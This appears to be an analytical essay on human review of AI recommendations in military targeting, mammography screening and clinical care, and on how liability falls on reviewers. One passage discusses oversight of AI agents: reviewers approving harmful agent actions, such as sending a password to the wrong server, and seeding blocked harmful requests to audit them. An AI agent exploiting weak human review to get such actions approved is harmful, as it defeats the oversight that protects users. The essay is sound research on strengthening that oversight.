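The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes many months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would separate the two causes somewhat better, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and without that information no choice of dates can isolate Maven's effect.

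The Somalia figures therefore don't show that Maven increased civilian harm, but they don't support the claim that it reduced harm either. The Pentagon has records it could use to test that claim. It could compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, and publish how often reviewers rejected the system's detections.

### Human judgment in US policy and the changes after Minab

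The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which sets a standard of "appropriate" human judgment, was due for an update by early September 2026. Any new wording may matter less for target lists than for weapons that choose their own targets, because a Tomahawk cruise missile sent to a location that a person approved is not autonomous, even if software recommended the location.

An international treaty on autonomous weapons might leave the same gap. Countries met at the United Nations in November to decide whether to begin negotiating one. Bot Mutiny reports that the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would exclude Maven.

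Other US decisions have favoured speed. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a permanent acquisition programme and called for AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone" of the military's plan for connecting its forces. The Pentagon also asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The company is challenging that decision in court.

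At the same time, the military had lost people whose job was to consider the civilians near a target. A programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. Some of them may have had an interest in saying so, but mapping who uses a building could have revealed a school.

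After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

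The public information is probably the most valuable of these additions because it gives reviewers evidence from outside the military's own database. The new flags are less reassuring because, according to CNN, the platform had already flagged the intelligence at Minab as old, and senior commanders overrode the warning. More warnings will help only if somebody has the time to investigate them and the authority to hold up a strike.

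Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a possible school, a person has to change the database entry, or the error will remain for the next planner who uses it. Central Command could reduce that risk by blocking any target with an unresolved warning until a named officer records what new evidence they examined. An officer in a hurry could still write a perfunctory note, but the records would at least show how often commanders went ahead without a fresh check.

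## Computer-marked mammograms

Breast screening provides measurements that the military cases lack. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and biopsies and cancer registries later show, in most cases, who had cancer. Researchers can therefore count the cancers radiologists catch and miss with and without the software. Older marking software was used in most US screening before large studies found that it did little or no good. A newer AI system did much better in a Swedish trial, where it was also used to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

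### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

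Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, with these results:

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers the radiologists caught | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Share of women without cancer they correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
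| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The small rise in the share of cancers caught could easily be due to chance, but the rise in recalls could not. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives the study's estimate that radiologists recalled 156 women without cancer for each additional cancer found with CAD. This estimate assumes that the rise in cancer detection was real.

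A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms found less harm. According to NEJM Clinician, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at facilities that adopted CAD, while the share of cancers caught did not change. The radiologists in the first study may still have been learning which marks to ignore.

Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and they found the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD, however, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become dangerous.

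Of the radiologists in this study, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. An earlier experiment by Taplin and colleagues suggests a plausible explanation for the lower detection rate with CAD. Radiologists in that experiment were less likely to act on some visible lesions if CAD had not marked them. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that the tissue was healthy.

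### How tests made the software look better

CAD had done well in tests where many of the women had cancer. In one such test, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that an earlier reading had missed. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, but it also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms from women without cancer, so a mark gave the radiologists almost no information about whether a woman had cancer.

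Even so, they caught more cancers with CAD (42% of readings, up from 32%), but also recalled more women without cancer (24%, up from 17%). That is about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer caught, a trade-off many people would accept.

The same software looks much worse in ordinary screening. North American programmes find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If four women in 1,000 had cancer and the marks changed radiologists' decisions by the same percentages as in the test, the marks would lead to about 70 more false recalls and 0.4 more cancers caught per 1,000 women. That is about 176 false recalls per extra cancer caught, close to the 156 that Fenton's group estimated. The match is partly luck, because the test used unusually difficult cancers, but the rarity of cancer among screened women can by itself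 make a reasonable trade-off a bad one.

An English trial was more favourable to CAD. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one radiologist with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers, and two radiologists without it caught 199. The single radiologist recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pair. CAD could apparently replace the second radiologist, but with five more recalls per 1,000 women.

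The US studies compared reading with CAD to the same kind of reading without it, whereas the English trial tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two. The English result could therefore mean that CAD helped a little, or that single radiologists were already nearly as good as pairs without it. The trial also shows that radiologists can ignore most of the marks, since those in the trial recalled far fewer women than the American facilities did.

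### People miss more when targets are rare

A low base rate also affects the reviewer directly, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. This is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory search by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

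There are two likely reasons. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they more often fail to look at it. They also want stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. Both habits are sensible in daily life, where an apparent sighting of something rare is usually a mistake, but in cancer screening they lead to missed cancers.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on 14 expert radiologists at a US hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported noticing. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, or less than two minutes per case.

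The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, and interruptions or fatigue in the clinic may explain part of the gap. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought they were reading real patients' mammograms, and Wolfe's experiment found a similar pattern. A reviewer tested on a set full of targets will probably miss more at work. The aviators in the 1994 simulation missed only 1.4% of the vehicles, but most of their scenes contained at least six.

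Marks could help with this problem by making people look where they otherwise would not. In Kunar's earlier experiments, people without medical training found more rare cancers when the mark was right, but missed many more when it was in the wrong place or absent. The 2022 experiments suggest that timing matters. Students missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the marks. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them on only 34% of trials.

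This is better evidence for judging first than the military experiments provided, but there are reasons for doubt. Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from the marks, even though the FDA already required American radiologists to read the image before looking at them. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people looked at less of the image on the first pass if they knew marks would follow.

### Deliberately wrong AI ratings

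Newer software can suggest a diagnosis as well as a place to look. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded when such a suggestion was wrong. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested rating was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

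| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Accuracy across the 40 mammograms works out to roughly 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced one, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

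These percentages compare the radiologists' performance after wrong suggestions with their performance after right ones, so they do not show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice. Real screening software may be wrong less often.

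A smaller experiment with brain scans does include an unaided comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that false marks don't sway experts, but it supports the view that skill protects people most when they can check a specific mark against the image.

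Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Showing probabilities did not clearly reduce soldiers' errors in the augmented-reality experiment, so this remedy in particular needs testing on radiologists before hospitals rely on it.

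### The Swedish trial

In Sweden, as in most of Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists always saw the score, but the software marked suspicious areas only on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. The AI therefore directed attention within some images and decided which women got a second reader, but at least one radiologist read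 every mammogram.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (338 of 420) | 73.8% (262 of 355) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
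| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings per woman, first 80,000 women | 1.16 | 2.08 |

The last row comes from the interim results and amounts to 44% less reading work. Those results also show how different this system was from the older software. Radiologists with AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group, and recalled only three more women who did not have cancer.

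Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) treats the 12% reduction as established, which the data do not support.

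The higher share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening round would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. Of the 41 extra cancers in the interim results, 22 were in situ. But the AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59. Results from later screening rounds should help show how much the women benefited. Even if the benefit is small, matching two radiologists with little more than half the readings is a considerable success.

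### Why the newer system did better

Greater accuracy is probably a large part of the explanation. The developers had trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries. Older CAD marked most healthy mammograms, whereas the Swedish system marked only those it scored as riskier, so radiologists had less reason to dismiss its marks.

The way the programme used the score probably helped too. In an invented example, six women in 1,000 have cancer, and the 100 highest-scoring mammograms include four of theirs. The second radiologist then reads a group in which one woman in 25 has cancer, instead of one in 167. The extra reading goes to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and the prevalence effect should be weaker there because cancers are less rare.

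A radiologist who sees a low score may search the remaining 900 mammograms less carefully. But someone still reads each of them in full, whereas in target cueing, often no one fully searches the unflagged parts of a scene.

The trial tested the marks and the allocation of second readers together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from each. It also does not show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes. If the AI is seldom wrong, the programme could find more cancers than before even if radiologists followed most of its wrong suggestions, as they did in the Dratsch experiment. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and less experienced ones might do worse with the same software.

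Two other conditions made the success possible. They cannot explain why the newer system beat the older one, because both conditions were also present in the United States. The first is a stable task. Radiologists look for the same disease in the same standard views each year, and the trial used a single version of the software. The error rate on last year's mammograms is therefore a fair guide to next year's, at least until the clinic changes its equipment or updates the software.

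The other condition is outcome feedback, meaning that somebody later learns which decisions were right. A biopsy can show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a registry can reveal a cancer in a woman whom the radiologist cleared. The feedback is slow and imperfect, and an individual radiologist may never hear about a miss. But it gave developers labelled images to train on and let researchers discover that CAD was not helping. Without it, the American clinics could have kept citing the software's good test results. Even with it, nine years passed between the FDA's approval and Fenton's study, so outcome feedback protects people only if somebody collects and acts on it.

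### Outcome feedback for AI agents

The reviewer of an AI agent usually lacks both of these conditions. Agents' tasks change from day to day, and so does what counts as a harmful action. Feedback is also patchy. If an approved command breaks a program, the user will probably find out within minutes. If the command sends a password to the wrong server, the user may never find out, or may learn of it months later without connecting it to that approval. When a user rejects a request, nobody normally checks whether it was harmless, whereas a biopsy checks whether a recalled woman has cancer. Users may therefore learn to avoid only the mistakes that show up quickly.

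An organisation could create some of this feedback artificially. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to audit their radiologists, and a company could do the same with harmful agent requests that are blocked from running. The share that reviewers approved would directly measure how much control they have. The company would need a fair number of tests, because even the hospital's 15 misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The tests would also have to be rare enough not to make reviewers unusually alert, and they would cover only the kinds of harm someone had thought to include.

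A developer could also copy the Swedish method of sending the riskiest cases to a second reviewer. This may be worth trying even with a rough risk score, but a score that rates a dangerous action as safe would steer attention away from it. Researchers in Sweden could check the scores against two years of cancer diagnoses, and a developer would need a comparable record of which approved actions later caused harm.

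## Clinicians who answer for AI advice

The law usually still treats a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation as the person who made the decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that this can be unfair. Just as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, a person acting as a liability sink absorbs legal responsibility for a system's errors, but without matching control over the system. Their account of how English law produces this result is convincing. It is harder to establish how much control clinicians lack, and moving liability elsewhere would create its own problems.

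### The insulin recommendation

Lawton and colleagues give the example of a system that reads a diabetes patient's electronic records and recommends starting insulin. The clinician also examines the patient and learns about their circumstances and wishes, which the records may leave out. The clinician then accepts the recommendation or replaces it with their own decision. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

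Clinicians can reject the AI's recommendation, but this gives them less control than it appears to, because they may not know whose records the developers used to train the system, or that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The recommendation may also make them doubt their own judgment. Lawton and colleagues think that deciding first and checking the AI afterwards avoids the problem only when the clinician and the AI agree. That seems too pessimistic, because clinicians can at least use disagreements to identify which cases need a second look.

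Developers have a commercial reason to have a clinician confirm the system's output. A system that supports clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one that makes diagnoses, because regulators approve them differently. So a product may include this step even if nobody has tested whether clinicians catch the system's mistakes.

The article argues about how existing law would apply, and it describes no case in which a court held a clinician liable for following AI advice. Its lead author, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals, declares being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

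### How fault reaches the clinician

If the insulin harms the patient and the patient sues, the easiest claim to make is usually that the clinician was negligent. The clinician acted last, so linking the injury to the clinician's decision takes less evidence than linking it to a programmer's.

If the claim succeeds, the hospital normally has to pay under vicarious liability, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This helps the patient, because the hospital has enough money to pay and the patient does not have to prove that the hospital itself did anything wrong. But the patient must still prove that the clinician was at fault.

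A product liability claim against the developer is much harder. The patient has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which may take expensive experts. The law in England and Wales is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which predates modern software. Under the Act, a program supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product. If it comes with hardware, the court considers whether the product was defective when the company supplied it, so later updates do not count. The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given what was known at the time. Suing the developer for negligence avoids some of these rules, but Lawton and colleagues expect significant difficulties with that claim too.

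A clinician who loses can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but has to show that the developer was itself liable for the patient's injury, and so faces the same obstacles. The developer's contract may also rule out such a claim.

The patient's lawyer chooses the cheapest claim that is likely to succeed, so nobody in this sequence has to decide that the clinician was mainly to blame.

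The hospital usually pays, so the clinician bears the finding of fault more than the cost. That can still be a heavy burden. Lawton and colleagues cite research on clinicians who suffered depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient. Clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong, but that is difficult if nobody can explain why the system recommended insulin. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failings, such as training staff poorly on the software. That would put the fault closer to the people who chose the system, but such failings are harder to prove than one clinician's mistake.

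In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, an American court held that the developer of software for preventing heart disease owed no duty of care in interpreting scans or making diagnoses, because the licence gave the clinic final responsibility for both. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which describes the case in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests that companies could reduce their legal risk by telling customers that AI should not replace independent medical judgment. A company can easily make such a statement whether or not doctors have the time and information to exercise that judgment.

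Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine at Stanford, thinks hospitals and clinicians may be more likely to be held liable when an AI tool has a person in the loop, because the error may be connected to how that person used the tool (Stanford HAI, *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?*, 2024).

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described a related pattern in public blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (posted online in 2016, final version published in a journal in 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator acts as a moral crumple zone by taking the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

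*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft's stall protection switched off. One of the less experienced pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back.

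The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators blamed a combination of training, communication, the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The rules for certifying autopilots also encouraged people to focus on the pilots, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

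The pilots did make mistakes, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the public can overlook designers and managers when assigning blame than that it blames operators who did nothing wrong. Operators also don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Blame seems most likely to fall on an operator when an accident is sudden and public, as when an Army board recommended a reprimand after a Patriot shootdown.

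Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, so the crumple zone and the liability sink can occur separately. A hospital might settle a claim without anyone publicly blaming the clinician. Clinicians also lack control in a different way from the pilots. Someone deciding whether to start insulin can usually take time to think, but may have no way to find out why the system recommended it.

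### Measuring the human's share

Whether such blame is fair depends partly on how much the person contributed to the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Let $Y$ be the machine's output and $Z$ the action finally taken. Human responsibility is then

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

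Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the machine's output, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that remains once the output is known.

If a clinician always follows the advice, anyone who knows the advice also knows the decision. For each possible output, one action has a probability of 1 and the others have a probability of 0. No uncertainty remains, so $H(Z \mid Y) = 0$ and the clinician scores zero. (The advice has to vary between patients. If the system recommended insulin for everyone and the clinician always agreed, $H(Z)$ would also be zero and the score would be undefined.)

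In an invented example, the system recommends insulin for half the patients, and the clinician is equally likely to override either kind of advice.

| Share of recommendations overridden | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| All | 0% |

A clinician who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who always did the opposite of the advice would score zero. The score therefore measures the clinician's independent influence on the decision, whether good or bad. It also can't be used to tell a clinician who checks every recommendation and finds it correct from one who never checks. Because the score is an average over many decisions, a court can learn little from it about the one patient whose case it is hearing.

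Douer and Meyer also calculate what an ideal reviewer would score. If the machine's sensitivity, its ability to tell real targets from harmless objects, is more than twice the human's, the ideal reviewer's share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. This assumes that the reviewer knows how good the machine is, uses all the information perfectly and has the same priorities as the machine's designers. If their priorities differ greatly, the reviewer should rely on the machine less. For example, a reviewer who cares far more than the designers about avoiding unnecessary treatment has a good reason to override even an accurate system.

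In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's verdict. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped more, which made the task harder. Each student worked with both a weaker machine, which was right 69% of the time, and a stronger one, which was right 87% of the time.

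| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The low-ability students had far more influence than they should have when they used the better machine. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Encouraging reviewers to override more often would raise their responsibility scores, but in a case like this it would also produce more errors.

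Comparing the ideal score with the measured one could be more useful than either alone. If even an ideal reviewer could add almost nothing, it is hard to justify blaming a real one for failing to correct the machine. If an ideal reviewer would add a lot but the real one scores near zero, the problem is the reviewer's effort, training or workload. To make this comparison for insulin, a hospital would need good records of when its staff overrode the advice and whether they were right.

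### The drone overseers

People's sense of responsibility also depends on the choices a system gives them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each situation began with a video from the drone. An alarm sounded after 30 seconds, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

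A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions or from only four, two or one. Those with one option could only approve or reject it, as in an ordinary confirmation step. In the first nine situations, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt for it.

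People with one option felt less responsible than those in any other group, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six options, so even one real alternative seems to have been enough to preserve it.

Faas and colleagues conclude that judgments about the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. That is right for the developer, but their detailed results show a difference in judgments about the AI between overseers with one option and those with six, so the evidence there is less clear. Overseers who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. Restricting overseers' options may therefore leave them with the impression that no human is fully responsible for a failure.

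The last situation also suggests how people can come to accept blame for something they could not control. No available action would have saved the drone, yet people who could choose between several actions felt more responsible for the crash than people who had only one. An organisation could exploit this by offering reviewers a choice between equally bad options. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

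The participants were not trained drone operators, and a crash harmed nobody. A doctor with a professional duty to the patient might feel responsible even when the software offers only one recommendation.

### Reasons to hold the clinician responsible

One argument for making a named person responsible is that they will take more care. In the drone experiment, the people who felt least responsible made the most accurate decisions, but this was mostly because the AI had left them only the correct action. Nobody had to catch a mistake by the AI in those nine situations, so the experiment cannot show whether feeling more responsible helps people do so.

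Liability can also improve oversight only when clinicians are able to check the AI's advice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a proposal by Sterz and colleagues that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and the intention to do the job well. The threat of a lawsuit may strengthen a clinician's intention, but it doesn't give them knowledge of which patients the system handles badly or time to find out.

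Holding clinicians responsible for AI advice may encourage them to agree with the machine. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it must document and justify the decision, and could be sued if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

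Suppose the doctor is confident to degree $p$ that the nodule is harmless. Let $M$ be the legal cost to the doctor of missing a cancer and $B$ the legal cost of an unnecessary biopsy. For a doctor who wants only to minimise legal risk, overriding the AI is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{M}{M+B}$$

If $M$ is ten times $B$, the doctor has to be about 91% sure. If the AI's warning makes a missed cancer harder to defend in court, so that $M$ becomes 30 times $B$, the doctor has to be almost 97% sure. Some caution is medically sensible, since a missed cancer can do much more harm than a biopsy. But this increase would come from the doctor's legal position, and it would happen even if the AI had added no useful information about the nodule.

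Some evidence supports this concern. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI to be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong, which would weaken the check their approval is supposed to provide. Lawton and colleagues foresee that clinicians will instead refuse to take the risk and turn the system off. Patients would then lose its correct advice as well.

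A better argument for the current arrangement is that injured patients need someone they can hold responsible. A patient may be unable to afford a case against a software company, and a claim against the clinician gives them a realistic chance of compensation. Exempting clinicians and changing nothing else would leave some patients with nobody they could sue successfully.

However, one party can compensate a victim while another is blamed. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver may well have deserved some blame, since police said the driver had been streaming a television show, but the family did not need a criminal case to get money from Uber.

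Victims may also want an explanation, and someone can owe them one without having been at fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this strict moral answerability. They apply it to people who set the rules for an AI agent before it starts work, because those people had an earlier chance to take precautions against the harm. By the same reasoning, the developer and the hospital should answer for the insulin system, since they had more opportunity than the clinician to test it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that accidents in complex systems may have no single root cause. An inquiry that examines only the clinician's actions could miss a fault that will harm other patients.

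The remaining argument compares AI to the other tools professionals already answer for, but they answer for only some of what can go wrong with those tools. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Medical Economics (2025) that early AI cases will probably resemble lawsuits over medical devices, in which patients target the manufacturer for defects. Doctors become involved when a device works properly but their use of it departs from the standard of care. If AI is like other tools, a doctor should answer for using the insulin system on the wrong kind of patient, and the developer should answer for a defect that makes its advice wrong. The comparison is therefore a poor argument for making the doctor answer for both kinds of error.

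### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says that healthcare providers in most US states are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them.

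The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, wants to change this. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that in November the AMA called for laws protecting doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that set who covers whose losses.

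The AMA represents people who would benefit from these laws, but its proposal about products doctors are required to use is fair. A hospital that makes doctors use a system takes away their simplest protection, which is declining to use it.

The general shield is more difficult because it depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require doctors to verify every recommendation, a developer could argue that any doctor who missed an error had not followed them, and the shield would be worthless. If the instructions require no checking, the shield would protect a doctor who approved everything without looking. A workable law would have to specify which errors a doctor could reasonably catch in the time available.

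Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, proposes a statute that would shift liability from the people who supervise AI to those who design, test and manage it. Tschider argues that a human in the loop can shield the developer and prevent anyone from properly examining an unsafe product. The statute would address the problem in the HeartWise case more directly than protecting doctors would, because a licence assigning final responsibility to the clinic would no longer be enough to protect the developer.

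Htin would keep negligence as the basis of liability but change what companies have to prove. American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden $B$ was less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

For a clinician who cannot see how the system reached its advice, $B$ may be enormous. The developer can often reduce the risk more easily, for example by making the system show when a patient differs from those in its training data. Htin would therefore presume the developer negligent after an unexplained injury unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised safety standard. Hospitals would have a separate duty to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and to train reviewers on how the system fails. Developers and hospitals would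 both have to monitor the system after its release.

Htin prefers this to strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development. The weakness of Htin's approach is that a company could comply by documenting that it followed a risk-management framework, without showing that clinicians catch the system's errors. Courts could also ask for evidence of this, such as the share of deliberately wrong recommendations that clinicians rejected in a test.

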